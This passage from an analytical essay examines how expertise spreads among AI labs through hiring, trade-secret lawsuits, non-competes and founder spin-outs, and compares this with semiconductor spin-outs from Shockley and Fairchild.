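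Meta's hiring of dozens of researchers is close to a natural experiment. If researchers take know-how with them, a lab that suddenly hires dozens of them should improve quickly. By August 2026, about a year after the hires, Meta was closing in on the leading American labs, but no Meta model was in the top three of Artificial Analysis' November ranking. Taken at face value, this suggests that hired know-how can bring a struggling lab back within reach of the frontier in roughly a year but doesn't put it in the lead.

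Meta changed several things at once, and nobody has shown how much of its improvement came from the recruits. Meta also offered them vast computing resources, and it could study its rivals' products and read the methods that Chinese labs published.

xAI provides a rough comparison. It lost eight engineers and executives to OpenAI in the summer of 2025, while Meta was hiring, yet by August 2026 it too was closing in on the leaders. One lab that had gained rivals' staff and one that had lost its own both caught up a good deal over the same period. With only two companies the comparison can't settle much, but it does count against the idea that recruiting was decisive.

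Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits left quickly, some of them for OpenAI. Such short stays may spread know-how in both directions, since a researcher who joins OpenAI after a few months at Meta has also seen Meta's plans. They also make it harder to judge from Meta's results how much know-how its recruits brought. Someone who leaves after a few weeks has probably contributed little to a model that took a year to build, though a few weeks is long enough to tell new colleagues which experiments failed at the previous lab.

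Meta had already decided to compete on language models when it hired people who knew how to build them, so the episode doesn't show that the recruits moved its strategy closer to its rivals'. Meta's internal records might show whether it changed its projects after particular people arrived.

### What xAI could not prove

American law does little to stop researchers from taking what they remember to a rival, as xAI found when it sued OpenAI. xAI alleged that two of the eight people who left for OpenAI, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken confidential material, including source code. It sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law that makes a company liable if it wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses a trade secret. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what the employees did but not what OpenAI did. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI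 dismissed with leave to amend* quotes Lin as saying that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees".

An earlier victory had weakened xAI's position. xAI had sued Li separately and won a temporary order that barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew the job offer. Because Li never started the job, xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used his knowledge, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

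Some American states allow a company to argue that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use its secrets. California rejects that argument because it would in effect ban people from joining a competitor, and the state does not enforce such bans. Merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation there, even if the person has a strong incentive to use it.

xAI tried again in March, this time concentrating on Li's job interview. It said OpenAI had sought him out because it lagged in his speciality, then asked him to present a past project to engineers who worked in that field. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. Asking candidates about previous work is a routine part of hiring, Lin wrote, and a different rule could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

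Lin also found that xAI had given too little reason to think OpenAI's interviewers knew they were hearing trade secrets. The first slide was marked "confidential", but the engineers, if they saw it at all, could have thought this referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment confidential. Even if they had recognised a secret, hearing it would not have been enough, because a company has to do something to obtain a secret in order to "acquire" it under the federal law.

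This still lets labs learn a lot from interviews. A lab can ask a rival's engineers to describe their past projects and hear how they think about a problem, even if it never hires them. The law bars it from encouraging them to reveal secrets and from using secrets it knows they had no right to share. The court ruled only on whether xAI's allegations were sufficient, so its decision is not evidence that OpenAI learned nothing.

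If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that its secrets shaped one of OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden compares this with a 2019 case in which the self-driving car company WeRide sued a rival founded by its former chief executive. The rival demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another WeRide employee had left, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The rival had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. This evidence persuaded the court to grant a preliminary injunction.

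Such clues are harder to find in a language model. Labs release new capabilities constantly and often match one another's within a year, so a quick success proves little. Engineers also cannot reliably trace a model's abilities to a particular file or idea. Lawsuits therefore probably reveal only a small part of the know-how that moves between labs.

### Hardware drawings and stolen files

Apple has accused OpenAI of much more direct conduct, in a suit about consumer devices rather than AI models. It filed the suit on 10 July 2026 against OpenAI, the hardware startup io Products that OpenAI had bought, and two former Apple employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple alleges that the two former employees used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop hardware and to get more information from Apple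 employees in job interviews. It also alleges that they told new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. Axios adds that the interview technique allegedly relied on Apple's internal codenames.

If Apple can prove this, it will have the evidence xAI lacked that people acting for OpenAI went looking for secrets. Using a rival's codename to prompt an answer in an interview goes beyond asking about past work. In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

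OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November, alleging that Apple sets up departing employees to be accused of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. The court has not ruled on either side's claims, though in October it ordered OpenAI to produce some records on a faster schedule.

More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School told Reuters that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees had taken confidential documents and it was using them (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026). The number of people hired doesn't affect whether the hiring is legal, though it probably has a large effect on how much know-how moves with them.

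The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, centered on documents. Prosecutors showed that he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then was founding one of his own. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes files on Google's AI chips and on the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding told investors he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology.

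A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

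Ding had taken detailed infrastructure plans, which a departing researcher normally has to leave behind. Yet there is little sign in the case that the files helped anyone much. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the defence told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, and the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Two thousand pages about a supercomputer are probably of limited use without engineers who have run one. Still, a prosecutor can prove that somebody copied a file much more easily than that somebody remembered an experiment.

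### Paying researchers to wait

Unlike its Californian rivals, DeepMind can enforce non-competes, which are agreements not to join a competitor. It is based in London, and English courts will uphold a non-compete that goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. Nolan wrote in 2025 that DeepMind was reportedly holding some AI researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months, during which they kept their normal salaries but had no work to do. In Britain, a similar arrangement during an employee's notice period is called garden leave.

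A wait like this makes specific secrets stale. Suppose secrets leak at a steady rate and last ten months on average, as in the earlier example of hoarded ideas. After six months, 55% of the secrets a researcher knew would still be secret, and after twelve months 30%. She would also have missed everything DeepMind discovered during the wait. If Amodei is right that the cost of a given level of model intelligence falls about fourfold a year, her recipes would be about half as efficient as the latest ones after six months and a quarter as efficient after twelve.

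Researchers keep their skill and judgement through a year-long non-compete. They still know how to rescue a failing training run and which lines of research looked hopeless. Non-competes can also make hiring harder, because a researcher with several offers may avoid an employer who can keep her out of a fast-moving field for a year. By Zeki's count, DeepMind made 49% of the hires of researchers and advanced engineers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. DeepMind also faced new competition there, and no one has measured how much its non-competes contributed to the fall.

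In California, labs have to pay people to stay. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra shares, to stop them from joining Sutskever's startup. Such offers may keep a valuable researcher for a while, but a rival can outbid them, and she can then start at once with her knowledge still fresh. DeepMind's enforced wait protects better against fast copying. It does much less to stop rivals from pursuing the same research directions, because a researcher will still have a sense of which ones are promising when the year is up.

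## What companies founded by former lab staff inherit

Founders can choose their company's plans, whereas researchers who join an established lab mostly work on plans it already has. What founders keep from their old employer therefore helps show how much of the similarity between labs comes from their shared origins.

### Where the labs came from

Many of today's labs have founders who once worked at Google. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei also worked there before joining OpenAI. Character.ai, Cohere and Sakana AI each have a co-founder who helped write the transformer paper. Mistral, the leading French lab, has one founder from DeepMind and two from Meta. Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 with a team drawn largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI.

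*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes a newer wave of "neolabs", many started by veterans of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's AlphaGo, started Ineffable Intelligence in London. His AlphaGo colleague Ioannis Antonoglou had already left in 2024 to found Reflection AI with Misha Laskin, another DeepMind researcher. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals.

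The Chinese labs have different origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot is a partial exception, since its founder, Yang Zhilin, did research at Google and Meta while earning his doctorate in the United States. Kahn and Goldman (2026) point out in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that DeepSeek and Moonshot have built competitive models without competing for the same talent as the American labs.

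| Company | Founded | Where its founders had worked | What it set out to do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Emphasis: safety research on large language models |
| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | Emphasis: open weights |
| xAI | 2023 | Largely Google, DeepMind and OpenAI | Emphasis: "truth-seeking", in Musk's phrase |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI and elsewhere | Method, according to Sutskever, who gives few details |
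| Reflection AI | 2024 | DeepMind | Emphasis: coding agents, then open weights |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Largely OpenAI | Emphasis: at first, tools for customising models |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | Meta | Method: systems that predict the results of their actions |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | DeepMind | Method: reinforcement learning without pretraining |
| Oak Lab | 2026 | Keen, John Carmack's AI company | Method: agents that never stop learning |
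| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | Emphasis: automating research |

The companies founded before 2024 all kept the method their founders already knew, and the clearest departures from it date from 2025 or later. In 2021 a small team could still expect large gains from scaling up language models. By 2025 several very rich companies were doing that, so a new company had more reason to try something else.

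### OpenAI's research in Anthropic's first papers

OpenAI (2020) announced in a year-end update that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. By June 2021, Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had both worked on GPT-3, had launched Anthropic with $124 million, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). Anthropic's first paper, in December 2021, combined two lines of research from OpenAI.

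One thing these companies inherited was scaling. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell along a smooth curve as models grew. Doubling the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, cut the loss by about 5%. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) then trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

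The other was learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two short video clips they preferred. They trained one network to predict these choices and used reinforcement learning to train a second network to earn high scores from the first. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

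| OpenAI paper | Date | Authors | Authors also on Anthropic's first paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (with DeepMind) | June 2017 | 6 | 2 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | 8 | 2 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | January 2020 | 10 | 5 |
| Brown and colleagues | May 2020 | 31 | 8 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | September 2020 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic's first paper was *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). At least 8 of its 22 authors had written papers at OpenAI, including Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the scaling work there. The team trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in "a substantially similar manner to GPT-3". They then measured how the ability to learn human preferences changed with model size, as Kaplan and McCandlish had done for the ability to predict text. In April 2022,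 *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) applied the method OpenAI had used for summaries to a general assistant. The researchers collected comparisons from crowdworkers, trained a model to predict them and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

In the papers, all of Anthropic's models also have a network width 128 times the number of layers, the same ratio as GPT-3's largest version. Kaplan and colleagues had found that this ratio could vary fortyfold with only a slight effect on performance, so Anthropic didn't need to choose 128. But engineers like powers of two, and OpenAI had published the figure, so an outsider might have picked it too.

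### Reading the papers or having written them

OpenAI had published all of these methods before Anthropic used them, so Anthropic could in principle have learned them by reading. Amodei is the only one of the summarisation paper's nine authors who is also on Anthropic's first paper. OpenAI had also released its 64,832 human comparisons for anyone to use.

Google could read the same papers but trained its assistant LaMDA differently. Bai and colleagues compare their method with those of LaMDA and OpenAI's InstructGPT, which both appeared in early 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked people to compare answers and then used reinforcement learning, while Google asked people to rate answers one at a time and used supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. DeepMind, which was then separate from the Google team behind LaMDA and had helped write the 2017 paper, also used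 human feedback in a system called GopherCite. These choices are consistent with the idea that people continue to use methods they helped invent, but they cover only a handful of projects, and Google may have had other reasons. Anthropic probably inherited a head start, since rivals widely adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

Publication alone was enough to spread one prominent mistake from the same period to DeepMind, which OpenAI's staff had not founded. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would make the model about 29 times larger but train it on only about 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind researchers reported in 2022 that model size and training text should grow about equally, and that developers had trained the large models of the time,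 including DeepMind's own, on too little text for their size.

Anthropic soon diverged from OpenAI, mostly by modifying methods its founders had brought with them. It left out the first stage of InstructGPT's training, in which the model learned from human demonstrations. Anthropic also trained its models to avoid harm, which OpenAI had not done with InstructGPT, and updated them with new feedback about once a week. The weekly updates had a precedent in the 2017 paper, co-written by Amodei and Tom Brown, which found that collecting feedback during training helped. *Constitutional AI* (2022) went further by replacing human labels of harmfulness with a model's judgments based on written principles. It still started with models that had learned to be helpful from human feedback, by the same process as before.

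### Leaving to try something else

Ineffable Intelligence rejects much more of what the big labs do. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, promises a system that learns everything from its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." The other labs use reinforcement learning too, but only after pretraining.

Ineffable's idea came from DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games in 2017, and Silver wants to extend that approach to everything else. Ineffable differs from today's DeepMind because it continues work DeepMind used to do. Nolan reports that DeepMind has organised itself more tightly around Gemini, and that current and former staff think this has displaced open-ended research. It isn't clear that DeepMind refused to back Silver's programme, but it was plainly putting its main effort elsewhere. Similarly, LeCun's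 AMI Labs continues the research his team was doing at Meta before Meta concentrated on language models.

Departures like these can make the field more varied but the parent lab less so. If the people who most want to work on something other than Gemini leave DeepMind, fewer are left to argue for alternatives in planning meetings. Whether the field gains variety depends on how far the new company can get with its own money. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion, which is huge for a startup but tiny compared with what the largest companies spend on AI in a year.

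The dissenters also share influences. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who once supervised Silver's doctorate, left Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Both Sutton and Silver want AI to learn from experience instead of from people, but they seem to disagree about where that experience should come from. Sequoia describes Ineffable's agent as learning in "a world built to teach it". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, argue that the real world is far more complex than any simulator, and that synthetic data is "a big mistake". Despite this difference, both companies will probably fail if learning from experience alone doesn't work.

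Discovery Loop is much closer to the mainstream. According to its website, it will use frontier AI models to propose, run and learn from thousands of experiments at once, starting with experiments in machine learning. The large labs are also trying to automate their own research, so Discovery Loop differs from them in emphasis. Dean and Ghemawat had led the building of much of Google's infrastructure, including its file system. Dean (2026) says in *Our Seed Round* that within days of its launch, Discovery Loop had built its own distributed file system, version control and software for scheduling work across a cluster of computers. A system for 43 people has to handle far less than Google's, but losing access to a former employer's code may delay experienced founders only briefly.

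Silver and three of his co-founders at Ineffable worked on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Discovery Loop's founders also list AlphaStar among their achievements. Ineffable rejects pretraining, while Discovery Loop builds on pretrained models, so people who worked on the same project can still choose different directions.

The new companies also keep ties to the labs their founders left. Ineffable runs on Nvidia chips rented from Google Cloud, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in Discovery Loop. Relying on standard chips exposes even a company with an unusual method to the hardware lottery.

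### Founders who go back

Thinking Machines has lost many of its founders to rival labs. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* lists six founders: Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026, less than a year after the company's launch, Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another founding team member. Weng left in July, and Axios cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI.

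A founder's return can make two labs more alike, because the old employer learns what the new company tried and the new company loses someone who wanted to do things differently. Thinking Machines may not have differed much from OpenAI to begin with. By January 2026 it had released one product, a tool for customising other developers' open models, and some research on training methods. OpenAI put Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz under its head of applications rather than its head of research, which suggests that it wanted them more for products than for a new research direction.

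A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were more about money than anything else, although unclear product plans had also frustrated some staff. Kahn and Goldman add that new labs may struggle to get enough chips. If so, a richer lab could hire a new lab's founders, and their promising alternative could disappear before anyone found out whether it worked. Labs with a truly different method may be less exposed to this, since their researchers would have to give up the method to go back.

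### Does common descent make labs alike?

Common descent probably makes a new lab resemble its parent for the first few years, especially in how it does research, but the resemblance should then fade. If a company starts with all of its parent's methods, and each then replaces a fifth of its methods every year without ever choosing the same replacement, they will share 64% of their methods after one year, 26% after three and 11% after five. Amodei left OpenAI almost six years ago, so if its methods and Anthropic's are still alike, most of the likeness must have come from later contact or from common conditions. Large commitments, such as the belief in scale that both companies still hold, can last much longer than methods.

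The Chinese labs show that a company doesn't need founders from an established lab to take the same broad approach. DeepSeek has no founders from OpenAI or Google, but it also trains large transformers and improves them with reinforcement learning. It could learn those methods from papers.

Researchers could adapt the before-and-after test of staff moves by comparing pairs of labs at the same date and with similar amounts of compute. If offshoots inherit methods from their parent labs, a parent and its offshoot should share more optional details than unrelated labs do, and the difference should be largest just after the founding. If common conditions explain the similarity, related and unrelated pairs should overlap about equally. The test should count only methods the parent had not published, so for closed labs it would again require internal records. Outsiders could attempt a rougher version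 with papers from 2020 to 2022, when several of these labs still described their training in some detail.

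## What semiconductor spin-outs in Silicon Valley show

Chip companies lost engineers to one another decades before AI companies did. Economists have since traced which companies kept their leads, and whether people who left to found a rival kept making the same products.

### From Shockley to Fairchild

In 1955 William Shockley, who had helped invent the transistor at AT&T's Bell Labs, started a company in Palo Alto to make silicon transistors. He then turned to another of his inventions instead, and in 1957 eight of his staff resigned and founded Fairchild Semiconductor to make silicon transistors themselves. One of them was Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel.

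Much of the know-how that Fairchild's eight founders needed was already open. Moore (1998) recalls in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology* that a settlement with the US government obliged AT&T to license its semiconductor patents on favourable terms. Bell Labs also presented its research to the licensees at a conference, and Shockley's company had the papers. Of the eight, only Robert Noyce had worked on semiconductors before joining Shockley.

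In their year and a half with Shockley, Fairchild's founders learned mostly what could go wrong. At Fairchild, Moore's transistors leaked current until Noyce suggested plating the silicon with nickel, which Bell Labs researchers had described as a cure for a different fault. Moore then remembered that his best results at Shockley's had come from wafers he had accidentally spattered with molten gallium. In both cases, liquid metal had apparently absorbed the impurities. No paper would have reported the spoiled wafers, but remembering them helped Moore understand why the nickel worked.

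### The silicon-gate process

Noyce and Moore left Fairchild in turn and founded Intel in July 1968. Intel bet on a manufacturing process that Fairchild was still developing.

In a metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate turns a current on or off in the silicon below. Manufacturers made the gate from aluminium. According to the Computer History Museum's *1968*, Boyd Watkins of General Microelectronics described a gate made of silicon in 1965, and three Bell Labs researchers built transistors with one in 1967. Federico Faggin joined Fairchild in February 1968 and, with Tom Klein, turned the idea into a process for making whole circuits. Fairchild sold the first chip made with this process that year.

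Faggin's boss, Les Vadasz, left for Intel, as did Andrew Grove. In *The Birth of the Microprocessor*, Faggin recalls that both were familiar with his work and that Intel adopted the process. Even with that knowledge, Intel had trouble getting the process to work. *Intel at 50* (2018) quotes Intel's first process engineer, Tom Rowe, who said that every time the team fixed a problem, "we'd uncover another one". Intel was nevertheless selling a silicon-gate memory chip in 1969. Faggin followed in 1970 and used an improved version of the process to design Intel's first microprocessor.

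Fairchild still had the process too. Electronics' *A faster generation of MOS devices with low thresholds* (1969) describes both companies as committed to it. But Fairchild never became a major seller of MOS chips. A 2007 Electrochemical Society article describes how Fairchild struggled to transfer MOS technology from its research laboratory to its factory a few miles away, and how few customers wanted the MOS chips it did develop. Moore mainly blames Fairchild's success with an older kind of circuit, which kept the company busy. In this case, know-how moved more easily to a new company, along with the people who had it, than from Fairchild's laboratory to its factory.

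Other firms might have developed the process even if no one had left Fairchild, since Bell Labs and General Microelectronics already had the basic idea. The people who left probably gave Intel a head start of months or years on a process it could eventually have acquired without them.

### What patents show about hiring

Economists have looked for the same pattern in patents. A patent lists earlier patents that it builds on, so if a company starts citing a rival's patents more often after hiring one of the rival's engineers, the engineer may have brought the knowledge. In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut traced citations to important semiconductor patents and linked them to the job moves of the engineers who held such patents. They found that knowledge stayed local in some regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that engineers' moves between firms helped spread it there.

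Almeida's thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, adds that knowledge of chip design spread locally but knowledge of chip manufacturing did not. Manufacturing probably depends more on equipment and large teams, which one engineer can't bring to a new employer. But companies can also keep a process secret more easily than a chip they sell, so they may patent it less, and patent citations would then miss some of the knowledge that spread. Manufacturing knowledge did move in the case of the silicon-gate process, which went with a group of managers and researchers who had worked together.

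Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, used the patents of engineers who moved from American to foreign firms to study when a firm learns from the people it hires. The new firm learned more if it had relied less on its own earlier inventions, if the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and if the engineer worked outside the firm's main field. A firm therefore seems to learn most from recruits when it is branching out into a new field. Such hiring makes the firm's research more varied, but it can also make two rivals more alike, because the old employer already knew the new field.

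### Job-hopping, culture and the law

Saxenian argued in *The Growth of Silicon Valley* that explanations of the region's success had focused on free markets, Stanford University and military spending and overlooked the family-like ties among its engineers. In a 1994 book, she credited a culture in which engineers moved freely between firms. The law professor Ronald Gilson replied in 1999 that this culture depended on a legal accident of the 1870s, California's refusal to enforce non-competes. An employer loses what it spent on training when an engineer leaves, so Gilson expected employers to use non-competes wherever they could, even if the whole region would gain from letting people move.

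*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) provided the first good figures on job-hopping, using a monthly government survey. From 1994 to 2001, interviewers asked people whether they still worked for the same employer as the month before. The main sample contained 2,972 college-educated men in the computer industry, of whom 1.95% changed employers in an average month. The rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in Silicon Valley than elsewhere. Over a year, roughly 27% of the men in Silicon Valley would change employers at least once, compared with 20% of those in other computing centres.

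Gilson's explanation predicts equally high rates of job-changing in the rest of California, and Los Angeles and San Diego did have them. But when Fallick and colleagues counted only moves from one computer firm to another, which matter most for spreading secrets, the rate was clearly higher only in Silicon Valley. That fits Saxenian's account better, although the survey's industry categories may have missed some moves between related firms. The study also could not reliably distinguish California's rate from Massachusetts's, even though the two states had very different rules on non-competes. Outside computing, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, and since California's law covers every industry, the law alone is not enough to produce a culture of job-hopping.

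Michigan provided a cleaner test of how non-competes affect mobility. In 1985 its legislature repealed a ban on them, apparently by accident, while reforming antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to track inventors before and after the change, and reported in 2009 that Michigan inventors' mobility fell by about 8% relative to inventors in states that still barred non-competes. The fall was larger for specialists in narrow technical fields, and AI researchers probably resemble them. Because employers had not asked for the repeal, this is good evidence that non-competes reduce mobility, but it does not show that mobility made Silicon Valley grow.

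Spin-outs may also cause job-hopping. *Spinoffs and the Mobility of U.S. Merchant Semiconductor Inventors* attributes much of the higher mobility in Silicon Valley to hiring by the new companies that kept forming there. It finds this effect even before the industry clustered in the region, and argues that spin-outs would increase mobility even without a ban on non-competes.

### Disagreements that became companies

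In *Silicon Valley* (2007), the economist Steven Klepper identified 91 semiconductor spin-outs, 24 of them from Fairchild. A firm that was ever among the top 20 by sales produced about one spin-out every ten years, compared with one every 28 years for other firms. All 21 spin-outs that reached the top 20 had a founder who had worked at a top-20 firm.

Klepper found that many of the leading spin-outs began with a disagreement about which technology to develop. Companies had to choose before anyone knew which would work, and early versions of the technologies that eventually succeeded were often slow, unstable or expensive.

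| Spin-out | Parent | What the parent had neglected or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Fairchild | Shockley | Silicon transistors |
| Signetics, Amelco | Fairchild | Integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip |
| Intel | Fairchild | MOS products |
| LSI Logic | Fairchild | Chips designed for one customer's application |
| Linear Technology | National Semiconductor | Analog chips |
| Cypress | AMD | CMOS, a slow but low-power type of MOS circuit |

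Founders like these acted on evidence that they had seen inside the company and that its managers had discounted, which is the opposite of joining an informational cascade. Moore, for example, was frustrated that Fairchild led the industry in MOS research but could not turn it into products. This suggests that research is more varied when people can easily leave, because they can pursue an idea elsewhere after one company refuses it.

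However, Klepper's cases are successful companies, whose founders had good reason to remember technical disputes in which they were proved right. People also left for other reasons. National Semiconductor's new leaders left Fairchild partly because it gave them few stock options, and AMD's founders left after an outsider took over and brought in his own managers. AMD also set out to make chips that Fairchild already sold, according to a timeline by Dr Jeff Software.

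### Same methods, different products

Klepper's later data show how much the spin-outs inherited. *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* examines 623 companies that began making integrated circuits between 1965 and 1987. Fairchild had pioneered the monolithic type, which has all its components in one piece of silicon and eventually dominated the industry. In Silicon Valley, where nearly all the newcomers descended from Fairchild in some way, 92% made monolithic circuits from the start, compared with 47% elsewhere.

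Klepper reports from related work that spin-outs were also more likely than other new firms to make the same types of circuit as their parent firms. But they cannot simply have taken Fairchild's customers. Fairchild's market share never exceeded 13%, but by 1980 four of its spin-outs, Signetics, National, Intel and AMD, together held 32%, and Fairchild still had 7%. Klepper concludes that the spin-outs must have done some things differently, and admits that his theory of inheritance does not explain what.

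The silicon-gate process suggests that an industry's methods can converge even as its products multiply. Intel's founders kept a method they knew from Fairchild and used it to make computer memory, a product in which Fairchild was weak. According to the Computer History Museum, silicon-gate MOS became the standard process for all but the fastest new chips within about five years.

Fallick and colleagues offer a model of why this combination can work so well. Suppose several suppliers each design their own version of a component, and each design's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. On average, the best design scores 50 with one supplier, 80 with four and 90 with nine. The winner then hires the losers' engineers and supplies everyone. Employers and workers invest less in training when they expect to part. In the model, however, the gain from adding suppliers always outweighs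 this loss if workers keep at least a third of the value they produce in a new job.

The benefit depends on the suppliers trying different designs first. If all nine had copied one design, the best would score 50, the same as with one supplier. Job-hopping spreads the best design if it happens after the results are known, but earlier moves may reduce the number of designs to choose from.

### Whose lead got shorter

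A chip maker's lead in a technique usually lasted a few years. Texas Instruments began selling silicon transistors in 1954, two to three years before its competitors, and had 20% of the semiconductor market by 1957. Intel's silicon-gate lead lasted at most about five years before the process became standard. Neither example shows how long the lead would have lasted if engineers had not changed employers.

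A comparison of TI and Fairchild comes closer. Both pioneered silicon transistors and integrated circuits, but TI, in Dallas, produced far fewer spin-outs and remained an industry leader for decades. Fairchild declined, and National, its own offshoot, bought it in 1987. This is what we would expect if departures erode a lead. But Fairchild was also poorly managed, which drove people out and would have hurt the company even if they had stayed, so the departures may have been as much a symptom of its decline as a cause.

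There is less evidence that engineers who changed jobs helped established companies catch up. Of 294 companies that began with other kinds of integrated circuit, only 13% ever made a monolithic one, and Klepper found no evidence that being in Silicon Valley improved their chances. Some may not have wanted to switch, and few were in Silicon Valley. Still, the pattern suggests that engineers who left Fairchild shortened its lead mainly by creating new competitors.

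### Where the comparison with AI fails

Chip makers had ways to share technology that AI labs mostly lack. Patents put inventions on the public record, and licences let rivals use them openly. For example, Fairchild and TI settled their dispute over the integrated circuit in 1966 by licensing each other's patents. AI labs protect their training methods mainly by secrecy, so a recruit's memory may be a rival's only source. Customers also pushed chip makers to share. A manufacturer that designed a chip into its product often wanted a second source, a company that could supply an interchangeable part if the first supplier failed. An AI customer can usually switch to a different model, so it has less reason to demand that two labs make the same one. Licensing and second sourcing therefore shortened some chip makers' leads, and staff moves alone may do less to shorten leads in AI.

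Chip companies could also specialise more easily than AI labs can. An engineer whose employer neglected analog chips could start a company and sell them to customers who needed nothing else. The frontier labs all sell general-purpose models that compete for many of the same tasks, so a spin-out has less room to be different and still earn money.

The biggest difference between the chip spin-outs and the new AI labs is the cost of entry. Intel started with $3 million, according to its anniversary history, or less than $30 million in today's money. Ineffable Intelligence raised more than 35 times as much. Fairchild's founders could also build equipment they lacked. To make the first masks for printing patterns onto silicon, Noyce and a colleague went to a San Francisco camera shop and chose three well-matched lenses made for 16-millimetre movie cameras.

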